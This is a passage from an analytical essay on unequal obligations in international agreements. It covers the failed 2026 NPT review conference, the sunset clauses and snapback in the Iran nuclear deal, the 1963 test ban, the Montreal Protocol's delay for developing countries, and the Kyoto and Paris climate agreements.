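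American guarantees cannot explain every case either. Egypt has no guarantee and borders nuclear-armed Israel, but it has not built a bomb. Ireland and South Africa have no guarantee and no hostile nuclear-armed neighbour, so they may see little use for a bomb. South Africa once built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. Lamola links its later policy to the end of apartheid and humanitarian aims, and does not mention any progress on disarmament by the five.

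Chatham House also notes that far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. That is good news for the treaty as a whole, but it fits all of these explanations. Tobias Risse's statistical work, described earlier, links a smaller state's support for arms control to its rivalries with major powers. This finding fits best with the view that states follow their interests.

The pledge may have more effect on what states do short of building a bomb. A government that feels cheated can stay non-nuclear and still refuse stricter inspections, or decline to help punish another state that breaks the rules. This is plausible and would explain why governments fight so hard over review documents, but the evidence here is too limited to estimate the effect's size.

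### New York, 2026

The eleventh review conference met from 27 April to 22 May 2026. On the first day, the United States objected to Iran's nomination as one of the conference's largely ceremonial vice-presidents. WSB-TV's *US and Iran clash over Tehran's nuclear program* reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, opposed an American vice-president in return.

The nuclear states also disagreed about which of them Article VI binds most. The American delegation stressed that all five have disarmament duties and proposed talks among them. China refused, and its disarmament director, Sun Xiaobo, said that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Article VI does bind every party in the same words, but an equal duty to negotiate favors the state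 with more warheads if the talks start from what each side already has.

Despite this quarrel, the five worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft document. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided, issued five versions, which shrank from 13 pages to eight. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026), a commentary written during the conference, and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describe the main cuts.

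| Subject | Earlier drafts | Later drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing nuclear war | "Agree to measures" needed to prevent it | "Explore voluntary measures" to reduce risks |
| New START | A call for Russia and the United States to keep to its limits | Removed |
| Permanent arsenals | Indefinite extension of the NPT does not mean indefinite possession | Removed |
| Artificial intelligence | Human control over nuclear weapons at all times | A general mention of emerging technologies |
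| Reports by the five | Interactive discussion in plenary, in every review cycle | Discussion in a "private plenary", in the next cycle only |

The reporting rule might have been the most useful gain for non-nuclear states. The third revision would have given each of the five nuclear-weapon states its own session at every review conference, with questions that other parties had submitted in advance. These sessions could not have forced anyone to disarm, but the five would have had to explain themselves to the other parties. The last draft kept the discussions but, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), probably excluded civil society and international organisations.

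The final text even asked for less than Article VI does. It called for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions", rather than urgent negotiations on disarmament. The Arms Control Association complained that the nuclear states would not agree to language already in the treaty. The text could not have changed Article VI, which has its own amendment procedure. But had all parties adopted it, a government accused of breaking its duty to negotiate could have quoted it to suggest that dialogue was enough.

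The Arms Control Association described the draft as reaffirming the promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010, but Rauf found that the drafters had replaced "reaffirmed" with "recalled". Non-nuclear states did win one argument. Despite American opposition, they kept a passage urging the nuclear states to ratify the test ban treaty and continue their moratoriums on testing.

Russia used the language of equality to resist closer scrutiny. Another passage would have applied the principles of irreversibility, verifiability and transparency to disarmament. In a United Nations transcript, the Russian delegate objects to "singling out Article 6" and proposes that all parties apply the principles to the whole treaty. Non-nuclear states already accept inspectors under Article III. Russia's change would have removed the special attention to disarmament, the one area where the five nuclear states have no inspectors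 to satisfy.

### The sentence that named Iran

On the last day Viet dropped paragraphs on North Korea, on Zaporizhzhia and on American nuclear weapons in allied countries. One passage remained in brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not agreed on. Most of it was general, expressing concern about states that had not complied with their inspection agreements and calling on them to return to compliance. But it ended by emphasising that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

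The United States insisted that the document name Iran, and Iran refused. Viet decided not to put the document to the conference, so no delegation had to vote it down in public. "No one blocked consensus," he told reporters, but he called the Iran sentence "a very important reason" for the failure (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026)). For the first time, three review conferences in a row had ended without an agreed outcome. The United States then tried to save the section on future reviews as a separate decision, but Russia, China and Iran opposed that.

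The sentence would have added very little legally, because Article II already forbids Iran, like every other non-nuclear party, to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran had even used almost the same words about itself in the 2015 nuclear deal, but as a promise it made in a bargain. In New York, other governments wanted to state them as a prohibition on Iran.

Naming Iran also meant that the sentence would have applied only to Iran, regardless of how Iran or any other country behaved. A rule about states that violate their inspection agreements applies to any violator until it complies. According to Rauf, Iran objected to being named alone in a document that otherwise treated all parties equally.

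Read literally, the word "never" also denied Iran an option that every other party kept. Article X lets any party leave the treaty on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. However, a conference document could not have taken that right away from Iran.

The definition of a nuclear-weapon state also comes close to naming the five countries it covers. It depends entirely on what a state did before 1967, so no other country can join the group, and a member would stay in it even after scrapping its last warhead. Yet non-nuclear states have tolerated the definition for more than half a century, perhaps because it is worded as a description and comes with a promise that the five will disarm.

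The United States and Israel had bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 and again in 2026, although the sites were under IAEA safeguards. The first draft covered both those attacks and Iran's own violations, but the last draft covered only the violations. Iran could object to this omission, and it may also have feared that its attackers would cite the sentence about its violations to justify another strike. American diplomats could answer that Iran had enriched uranium far beyond civilian needs and was not cooperating with inspectors, so treating it like any other party would ignore the most urgent case.

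Naming a country had not always prevented a conference from adopting a document. The 2010 document named Israel, and the American delegate "deeply regretted" it, according to the United Nations, but accepted the text. Israel had no vote because it was not a party to the treaty. Iran, which did have a vote, had little reason to give way, because the document it was holding up contained so few new commitments from the nuclear states. Elbahtimy found that many of the treaty's traditional supporters had also become indifferent to whether the conference adopted the document.

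## Inequality with an end date: the Iran nuclear deal

In May 2026 Iran refused to let an NPT conference single it out by name, but eleven years earlier it had accepted limits that applied to no other country. The deal concluded in Vienna on 14 July 2015 capped Iran's centrifuges, how far it could enrich uranium and how much enriched uranium it could keep. Most of the caps had an end date, and Iran would eventually have the same standing as any other non-nuclear party to the NPT.

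### What Iran accepted

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb needs about 90.

Iran negotiated the deal with Britain, France, Germany, the United States, Russia, China and the European Union. Under E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), it could use at most 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, to enrich uranium to at most 3.67 percent. Iran could keep up to 300 kg of enriched uranium, measured as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. According to a summary from Senator Manchin's office, the deal cut Iran's installed centrifuges from 19,000 to 6,104, including 1,044 that Iran could not use to enrich uranium, and its enriched uranium from 10,000 kg to 300 kg.

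The NPT sets no such ceilings. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands enrich uranium under inspection without any treaty limit on the number of centrifuges. A few countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, had promised not to enrich at all, but none had accepted Iran's combination of numerical limits.

The deal described Iran's obligations as "voluntary measures" and tied many of them to Iran's own long-term enrichment plan. The other governments accepted no limits on their nuclear programmes. They offered relief from economic sanctions in return for Iran's limits, so the deal was also an offset.

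### The timetable

The deal's time limits ran from two different dates. The UN's role ran from Adoption Day, which SIPRI dates to 18 October 2015. Most of Iran's nuclear limits ran from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, when, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps. The table combines these dates with the terms in the deal and in its implementation plan, *Annex V*, by the E3/EU+3 and Iran.

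| Date | What the deal provided |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | The commitments take effect and preparations begin |
| January 2016 | Iran's first cuts are complete, and the first sanctions relief begins |
| October 2023 | The EU lifts more sanctions, the US administration asks Congress to end others, and Iran seeks ratification of stricter inspections |
| January 2024 | Iran may make 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year, both advanced types, but without rotors |
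| July 2024 | Iran may test up to 30 centrifuges of each advanced type |
| October 2025 | The Security Council closes Iran's file, unless it has reinstated its old resolutions |
| January 2026 | The cap of 5,060 centrifuges ends, and Iran may make complete advanced machines |
| January 2031 | The limits of 3.67 percent and 300 kg end, as does the ban on enrichment at Fordow, an underground site |
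| January 2036 | Monitoring of centrifuge rotors ends |
| January 2041 | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate ends |

The UN's role would therefore have ended three months before the cap on centrifuges and more than five years before the limit on enrichment levels. Iran would still have had to meet its remaining obligations, but the deal's special procedure for restoring UN sanctions would have expired.

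Several duties had no end date. Iran promised never to seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, and never to run computer simulations of a nuclear explosion. For as long as its rebuilt reactor at Arak operated, it would send all of the reactor's spent fuel abroad. It would also tell the IAEA about any new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one, for as long as its basic inspection agreement was in force.

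The limit on extracting plutonium from spent fuel falls between a temporary and a permanent ban. Iran agreed not to do it for 15 years and stated that it "does not intend to thereafter", an intention that a later government could change.

### One clause for two audiences

The clause on equal treatment contains no date. Under it, equal treatment follows from "successful implementation" of the deal, but the clause does not specify who decides whether implementation has succeeded. The numerical limits, however, ended on fixed dates, whether or not other governments had come to trust Iran by then.

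In the preface, each side has its own paragraph on what the limits were for. Iran's describes them as "initial" limits, to be followed by a gradual move to a commercial nuclear programme. In theirs, the other governments say they expect to gain confidence over time that the programme is peaceful. An Iranian official could therefore present the restrictions as a delay on the way to a full nuclear industry, while an American official could present them as a test of whether the programme was peaceful.

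Later summaries differed in emphasis in a similar way. *Termination of Iran’s Arm-Related Transfers from 18 October 2020*, which appears to be an Iranian government fact sheet, sets out the deal's history under the heading "Terminations" and begins with the lifting of sanctions. Senator Manchin's office began its summary with the centrifuges Iran would remove. The Iranian document dates from five years after the deal, so it is only weak evidence of what officials in Tehran told the public in 2015.

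The end dates probably made it easier for Iran to sign. A permanent cap would have made its lower status permanent and ruled out industrial enrichment. With end dates, Iran's negotiators could say they had agreed to delay industrial enrichment without giving up the right to it.

### The American objection

American critics considered these same dates the deal's main fault, because Iran could obey every rule, collect the sanctions relief and then legally expand its enrichment. The Bipartisan Policy Center said the advanced centrifuges that Iran could start stockpiling after year eight would give the country a "surge capacity" as soon as the first limits ended.

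At the permitted rate of 400 machines a year, Iran could have had 800 advanced centrifuges by January 2026. If each did the work of five old ones (an illustrative figure), they would have matched 4,000 old machines, almost as many as the cap allowed.

But those 800 machines would have had no rotors, the parts that spin, and the IAEA would have monitored them continuously. Iran also agreed to keep to the same production rate after year ten, with no stated end date. By January 2031 it could have made about 2,800 advanced centrifuges in all. The critics were right that the deal permitted a large increase in capacity, but the increase would have been gradual and inspectors would have known about it in advance.

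The deal's defenders could also point to obligations that would outlast the caps. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015), published on the day of the deal, sorted the deal's provisions by duration. Inspectors would still have been counting centrifuge rotors ten years after the centrifuge cap ended, and the NPT would still have barred Iran from building a bomb.

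Defenders also argued that a 15-year limit was better than none, and that governments could use the time to negotiate a successor. This argument holds only if Iran would have refused a longer limit. A critic could reply that more years of sanctions would have produced better terms, but nobody can now test that. Defenders could cite one clear success, which was that by January 2016 Iran had disposed of 98 percent of its enriched uranium and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

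### The limits failed before they expired

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, calling the deal terrible and one-sided. The Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance* stresses that inspectors had verified Iran's compliance. American sanctions relief was easy to reverse because it rested mainly on presidential waivers. The administration was not due to ask Congress to repeal the underlying laws until October 2023.

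Iran then went past the limits in stages. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that in February 2021 Iran stopped allowing the stricter inspections and giving early notice of new facilities. Inspectors lost access to its centrifuge workshops at the same time. Iran had promised to give early notice for as long as its inspection agreement lasted, so it stopped fulfilling at least one duty with no end date along with the temporary ones.

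By 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60 percent. The total was more than 40 times the deal's limit of about 203 kg. These figures count only the weight of the uranium, as the IAEA does. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined nine days later.

All of this happened before January 2026, when the first major cap on enrichment was due to end. Iran therefore never reached the point critics had feared, when it could expand enrichment without breaking the deal. The deal broke down because one party left and another stopped complying, and either can also happen to an agreement with no end date.

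Fear of the end dates may have contributed to the deal's breakdown. A government that expects a limit on its rival to expire in eight years may prefer to renegotiate early, while the rival's programme is still small. Trump had other complaints about the deal, so the end dates alone can't explain his decision to withdraw.

### Sanctions that returned unless the Council voted

The UN Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously in Resolution 2231, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The deal included a procedure, usually called snapback, that reversed the normal effect of a veto.

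A participant that accused Iran of serious violations first had to take the dispute to a joint commission, which had 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers, an advisory board or both then had another 15 days, and the commission had up to five more. If the dispute remained, the accuser could notify the Security Council, which had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep its sanctions lifted. If the Council did not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions returned. The whole process could take as little as 65 days.

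A permanent member of the UN Security Council can normally veto new sanctions. Under the Iran deal, Britain, France or the United States could veto the continuation of sanctions relief, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to preserve it.

Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. Iran International reports that UN sanctions returned in late September, about three weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to end. Iran, Russia and China argued that the three governments had not used the procedure properly, so the old resolutions had never come back and Resolution 2231 had ended on schedule on 18 October.

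The end date applied only if the old resolutions "have not been reinstated", so it depended on whether the European notification was valid. The text favours the Europeans on one point, since it requires no vote to restore the sanctions. But the notification had to describe the accuser's good-faith efforts to settle the dispute, and the deal did not specify who would judge whether those efforts were sufficient. The Security Council could have settled the matter, but its permanent members were on opposite sides.

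Iran had no UN limits on enrichment if the resolution ended, but it had to stop enriching altogether, with no end date, if the old resolutions returned. In its reports, the IAEA treats the old resolutions as back in force. In November 2025 its governing board asked it to report on Iran's compliance with those resolutions, which the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) also cites.

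### Five years or twenty

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed in April. American and Iranian negotiators met in Pakistan that month and again argued about an end date. Washington asked Iran to stop enriching uranium for 20 years, and Iran offered five, according to *USA ustupují. Při jednáních požádaly Írán o pozastavení obohacování uranu*, a report on the Czech site Lidovky.cz based on American newspapers. The New York Times saw a risk that any deal would resemble the one Trump had left.

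Iran's offer was stricter than the 2015 deal in one respect, since it would have stopped enrichment entirely instead of capping it at 3.67 percent. But the halt would have been a smaller concession than it appears. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials had already said the country was no longer enriching because of bomb damage. The offer is therefore only weak evidence that Iran cared more about how long a limit lasted than about how severe it was.

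By May a source was suggesting a 15-year halt to enrichment as a compromise, according to News.ru's *Раскрыты новые детали переговоров США и Ирана*, a Russian report based on Axios. The United States was willing to let Iran resume enrichment afterwards, but only to 3.67 percent, and wanted any violation to extend the halt. Its other demands included dismantling three nuclear sites, a ban on underground nuclear work and inspections on demand, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *US proposes Iran new nuclear talks agenda*.

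The two governments agreed on a memorandum in June. According to American officials in AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), the draft called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium. The United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, so its concession was temporary too. The agreement collapsed in July, and the two sides had no contact through mediators until September, according to Reuters' *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months* (2026). They mainly disagreed over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

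In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). By mid-November inspectors still could not say where Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). Trump had just suggested that he did not need a deal. A week later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

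The United States had also increased its demands and now wanted written guarantees that Iran would not resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, asked what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it two months later, but he still thought a fair formula on enrichment was possible. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that on 1 December mediators were trying to restart the talks.

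### Why governments choose limited terms

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, argues that end dates can help governments reach agreements they would otherwise refuse. According to a reader's notes on her 2001 article *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, governments in her model may not know, when they negotiate, how an agreement will divide its benefits. If they fix the terms forever, one of them may face decades of losses. A limited term lets them see how the agreement works and then renegotiate.

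Suppose, with invented figures, that under an agreement one state will gain 3 units a year and the other will lose 2, but neither knows in advance which it will be. If the terms stay fixed for 20 years, one state gains 60 units and the other loses 40. Now suppose instead that the agreement lasts only five years, and they then renegotiate to split the net gain of 1 unit a year equally.

| | Luckier state | Unluckier state | Average |
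|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for 20 years | +60 | −40 | +10 |
| Renegotiated after 5 years | +22.5 | −2.5 | +10 |

Before signing, each state can expect the same average gain from either agreement. But the worst outcome is a loss of 40 under the first and only 2.5 under the second, so a cautious government might reject the first and sign the second. The drawback of this protection is that renegotiation takes time and can fail.

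*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) describes limiting an agreement's duration as a kind of insurance against events that governments can't control. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2020) finds that the typical agreement in a random sample has a limited duration, as do just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of the economic ones.

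Koremenos notes that this seems to contradict a standard view in international relations, that governments make their promises credible by limiting their own future choices. But the percentages for trade and the environment may not carry over to arms control, where a rival can arm once an agreement ends.

The Iran deal fits her theory only in part. Governments in 2015 were uncertain about Iran's intentions and about whether sanctions relief would last, but everyone knew which country would bear the nuclear limits. The end dates look more like one of the concessions made to win Iran's consent than like insurance for both sides. The NPT's original 25-year term fits the theory better, because the parties had to decide at the end of it how long to extend the treaty.

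The Iran deal made little provision for renegotiation. Ministers were to meet every two years and could adopt decisions by consensus, so they could have extended a limit only if Iran agreed.

### Who gains when nobody agrees

A sunset clause ends a limit on a fixed date unless the parties agree to extend it, while a review clause keeps the limit in place unless they agree to change it. The two clauses can produce identical limits for years, until the parties meet and fail to agree.

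| Rule | Result if the parties cannot agree | Whom it usually favours |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The limit ends | The party that wants to exceed it |
| Review clause, with changes by consensus | The limit continues | The party that it suits |
| Snapback in the Iran deal | The old sanctions return | The party that makes the accusation |

With the sunset clause, the United States would have needed Iran's consent to keep the cap of 5,060 centrifuges after January 2026. Under a review clause, Iran would have needed American consent to lift the cap. The sunset clause would also have strengthened Iran's bargaining position as the date approached, because Iran would have had less time to wait for the cap to expire.

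A sunset clause doesn't always favor the weaker party. When New START expired, for example, the country that could add warheads faster stood to gain more. A country that expects to fall behind may prefer a review clause, even if the limits currently restrict it more than they restrict its rival.

These defaults matter only while the parties stay in the agreement. The United States left the Iran deal without needing anyone's consent, so a review clause would not have kept it from leaving. If leaving is easy, a party that dislikes a permanent limit can treat it much like one with an end date. A sunset clause may then have the advantage of giving a government less reason to leave, since it can wait for a known date.

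The American proposal of May 2026 combined the two approaches. The halt on enrichment would have ended on a fixed date if Iran complied, and each violation would have postponed that date. This answers the objection that a country can break the rules while it waits for a limit to expire. It also gives great power to whoever decides what counts as a violation, and in 2025 governments could not agree on whether one had been properly reported.

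## One rule for all that binds some more than others: test bans and the ozone treaty

The Iran deal limited one country and gave most of the limits an end date. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 has no end date, and its prohibitions are worded the same for every party. France still refused to sign it, and China called it a fraud. Both governments wanted to run the kind of test that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were giving up.

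### The test ban of 1963

Article I of the *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963) bans all parties from setting off nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. Underground explosions remain legal as long as no radioactive debris crosses the country's borders. Any state can join, and any party can leave on three months' notice.

Article II gives the three founders, the "Original Parties", one privilege. Each can veto an amendment, because an amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including all three founders. At a conference in January 1991, non-nuclear parties proposed extending the ban to underground tests. The United States opposed the amendment, which was enough to stop it.

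The larger inequality in 1963 was how much each country had already tested. The table adds up the yearly figures in *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, which counts a few underwater tests with those in the air.

| State | Air tests to end of 1963 | Underground tests to end of 1963 | Air tests from 1964 | Underground tests from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
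| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 5 | 46 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |

The treaty's three founders had run 457 air tests before the ban. The treaty moved their testing underground, where they ran another 1,199 tests from 1964 on.

Skill at testing underground could explain why the United States, one of the treaty's founders, consented to it, since the country had done 89 underground tests by the end of 1962. The explanation does not fit the Soviet Union, another founder, as well, because it had done only two by then, the same number as France. But the Soviet Union also had data from more than 200 air tests, including tests of hydrogen bombs, which France did not have.

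### What China and France objected to

Zhou Enlai, China's premier, made much the same point to Kenyan visitors in September 1963. He told them that the three powers no longer needed air tests because they had "already gotten the essential data". According to the Wilson Center's transcript, *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation* (1963), he also complained that the powers could still test underground and go on making, storing and using nuclear weapons.

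Zhou exaggerated when he claimed that signatories had lost the right to possess nuclear weapons. The treaty does not cover possession. India joined it and still tested a device underground in 1974.

He had better grounds for suspecting that the ban was partly about China. Harriman, the chief American negotiator, reported from Moscow that he had used the spread of nuclear weapons to "hammer away at China". In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman also guessed that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was mainly preoccupied with his quarrel with the Chinese Communists.

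China had made a counterproposal on 31 July. Under the terms Zhou sent to other governments, reprinted in Peking Review (1963), all countries would destroy their nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them. As first steps, they would close every military base on foreign soil, create nuclear-free zones and stop all nuclear tests, including underground ones.

This rule too would have applied to every country but bound some more than others. China, which had no nuclear weapons, would have had to give up its plans for a bomb, while its rivals would have had to give up bombs they already had. The United States had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, along with most of the world's foreign bases.

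In a 1963 circular to its embassies, *Dépêche circulaire du Quai d'Orsay sur les expériences atomiques françaises*, the French Foreign Ministry argued that the treaty was not real disarmament because it did not destroy, limit or inspect any weapon. The ministry said the Americans and Russians had tested so much that they could stop testing in the air without endangering their security. It added that France's own programme was at most comparable to the one that had given Britain its bomb, and that Britain's programme had not caused such protests.

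The ministry was less convincing about the treaty's effect on the superpowers. It complained that they could go on enlarging their stockpiles, but also that the treaty would "crystallise" those stockpiles at their current size. These complaints could hardly both be true. The first was right, since the Soviet stockpile grew several times over in the next two decades.

Washington tried to win France over by offering something in return. President Kennedy planned to mention possible American nuclear assistance in a letter to President Charles de Gaulle, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* records a decision to keep that wording vague. In the *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, Kennedy asked de Gaulle to leave France's position open while they discussed the problems involved. De Gaulle publicly refused within days. According to Time's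 *Cold War*, he said the ban "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us".

The offer may have been too vague to show whether help with weapons could replace the right to test them. De Gaulle also wanted a force independent of Washington, which American help could not give him.

### Joining a ban after the last test

China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued that day, again called the treaty "a big fraud". It also pointed out that the United States had since carried out several dozen underground tests, which the count of American tests confirms.

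France moved its air tests from Algeria to the Pacific and ran 46 there between 1966 and 1974. It then switched to underground testing, after Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice. China ran its last air test in 1980. Neither country ever joined the 1963 treaty. Both developed hydrogen bombs through air tests that the treaty would have forbidden, so their complaint about its unequal effect was sincere, though it also served their interests.

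By contrast, France and China both signed a much wider ban, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, on the day it opened for signature, 24 September 1996. The treaty forbids nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground. France had carried out its last test that January and China its last on 29 July, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry notes that China was second to sign, after the United States.

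By then France had run 210 tests and China 45. China may also have wanted better relations with the West, and it has never ratified the treaty. But it gave up testing only when it needed tests less, as it had accused the three powers of doing in 1963.

In 1996 India was the late developer, having tested once. It voted against the text because it contained no timetable for nuclear disarmament. India also objected to the rule that the treaty could enter into force only after 44 specific states had ratified it. The drafters had chosen those states by a formula, based on who had taken part in the talks and who had nuclear reactors, but the treaty listed them by name. India had not agreed to be listed and regarded its inclusion as pressure on a sovereign decision.

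India tested again in 1998, and so did Pakistan. The Arms Control Association reported in October 2025 that the ban was still not in force because nine of the required states had not ratified it.

### A delay set by consumption per head

Unlike the test bans, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 set looser limits for late developers. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Industrial countries had built industries on them, while most people in China and India did not yet own a refrigerator.

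The first version of the ozone treaty required countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. UNEP's *Article 5*, in what appears to be the original wording, allows a developing country to meet each deadline ten years late if its annual consumption of the controlled substances is below 0.3 kg per person and stays there during the delay.

Only the second condition is a formula. The Protocol did not define "developing country", so its members agreed on a list at their first meeting in 1989. Countries on the list could apply for the delay, and the formula determined which of them got it and how much they could use.

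At 0.3 kg per person, China, with about 1.1 billion people, could have used 330,000 tonnes a year, slightly more than the United States used in 1986. India, with about 850 million, could have used 255,000. Both were then using a small fraction of these amounts, so the rule allowed them to increase their use greatly. It still suited the other parties better than having China and India outside the treaty, where they would have had no limit.

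The growth that the per-head limit allowed was also temporary. Once the delay ended, a developing country had to make its cuts from its average use in 1995–97 or 0.3 kg a head, whichever was lower. The Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol later applied the same rule to production. China and India were far below 0.3 kg a head, so their cuts would start from their actual use.

A second formula helped the Soviet Union without naming it. Under Article 2(6) of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, a party could add the output of certain unfinished factories to its 1986 production. The factories had to be part of a national plan made law before 1987 and be completed by the end of 1990, and the party's consumption had to stay at or below 0.5 kg a head. The Soviet Union had asked for this provision, and the conditions closely fitted its five-year plans.

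### How China and India came to join

Neither China nor India signed the ozone treaty in 1987, although its formula already favoured them. At meetings in London and Helsinki in 1989, they argued that the industrial countries had caused most of the damage and should pay poorer countries to switch to new chemicals. Waiting ten years would not make the switch any cheaper if foreign companies owned the substitutes.

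They had some power to insist, because growth in two such large countries could have cancelled much of what the others achieved. But Article 4 restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the Protocol, so a government that stayed out would have had fewer markets for any export industry it meant to build.

In London in June 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely and to set up a Multilateral Fund, which would pay the agreed extra costs of compliance for countries that qualified under Article 5. They planned to give it $160 million over three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. A committee with equal numbers of members from Article 5 countries and from the other parties would control the money, and a decision needed a majority in each group.

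Two further terms addressed the concerns of India and the United States. India had wanted its duties to depend on receiving help, and the amended text acknowledged that a developing country's capacity to comply "will depend upon" finance and technology. The United States had worried that the fund would become a model for much more expensive problems such as climate change, so the text also stated that the arrangement was without prejudice to other environmental issues. SALT I and the Iran deal contain similar disclaimers.

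China joined the ozone treaty in June 1991 and India a year later. The bargain left the delay for developing countries in place, and UNEP's text of the amended treaty gives 1 January 1999 as the last date by which a country could qualify for it.

The 0.3 kg rule was not enough by itself to persuade the two countries to join. Both turned down the delay in 1987 and joined only once it came with money. The trade restrictions probably helped too.

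The formula made the inequality easier for both sides to defend. A Chinese official could say the delay followed from China's low use per person. An American official could say that the same test applied to every developing country, and that any whose use rose above 0.3 kg per person while the test was open would lose the delay without a vote. If the treaty had named China and India instead, removing them would have meant new negotiations, and each could have blocked a change that required its consent.

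### Kyoto and the Senate

The climate negotiators divided countries into named groups. The UN climate convention of 1992 listed the industrial countries in its Annex I, and in 1995 its members agreed that the next round of talks would create no new commitments for the rest. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 gave industrial countries individual targets for 2008 to 2012, in most cases measured against their 1990 emissions. The United States was to cut its emissions by 7 percent and Japan by 6 percent, while China and India had no targets.

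In July 1997, before the text was finished, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The Senate urged the president not to sign any protocol that set new limits for industrial countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. It also urged him to refuse any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

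Although the resolution was not binding, the Clinton administration never submitted Kyoto to the Senate for a vote after signing it in 1998. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, complaining that it exempted most of the world, including China and India.

Byrd and Hagel asked for less than Senator Jackson's 1972 amendment, which had called for equal limits. A developing country could have met their first condition with a scheduled limit that still let its emissions grow, much as Article 5 had capped CFC use above what China and India were consuming. But they would not accept a treaty that left many countries without any numerical limit.

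Stronger states also object to visible inequality. The United States was the richest country in the talks and the largest emitter at the time, yet its senators thought a visible exemption for a growing competitor was reason enough to stay out.

The Senate had approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 in 1988, even though it gave developing countries ten extra years. The text may explain part of the difference, since Montreal's exemption had a cap and an end date and Kyoto's had neither. But the costs differed much more. A few companies made most CFCs and were developing substitutes, while cutting carbon dioxide meant changing how the whole economy produced energy. Byrd and Hagel's second condition suggests that many senators would have opposed Kyoto even if it had limited China's emissions.

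The Annex I list also became outdated, because no rule added countries as they grew richer or emitted more. South Korea joined the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 1996 but stayed outside Annex I. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter within about a decade of Kyoto but still had no target. Japan and Russia declined to take new targets for the years after 2012, and Canada withdrew from the protocol.

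### Paris: everyone chooses a number

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped Kyoto's division between countries with and without targets. Every party must submit a plan for its own emissions, called a nationally determined contribution, and a new one every five years. Each government decides what its plan contains.

Each country could therefore also choose how its target was measured. The United States promised to cut its emissions to 26–28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. China promised that its emissions would peak around 2030 and that it would cut the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output by 60–65 percent from its 2005 level. India also chose a target per unit of output. A fast-growing economy can meet such a target while its total emissions rise.

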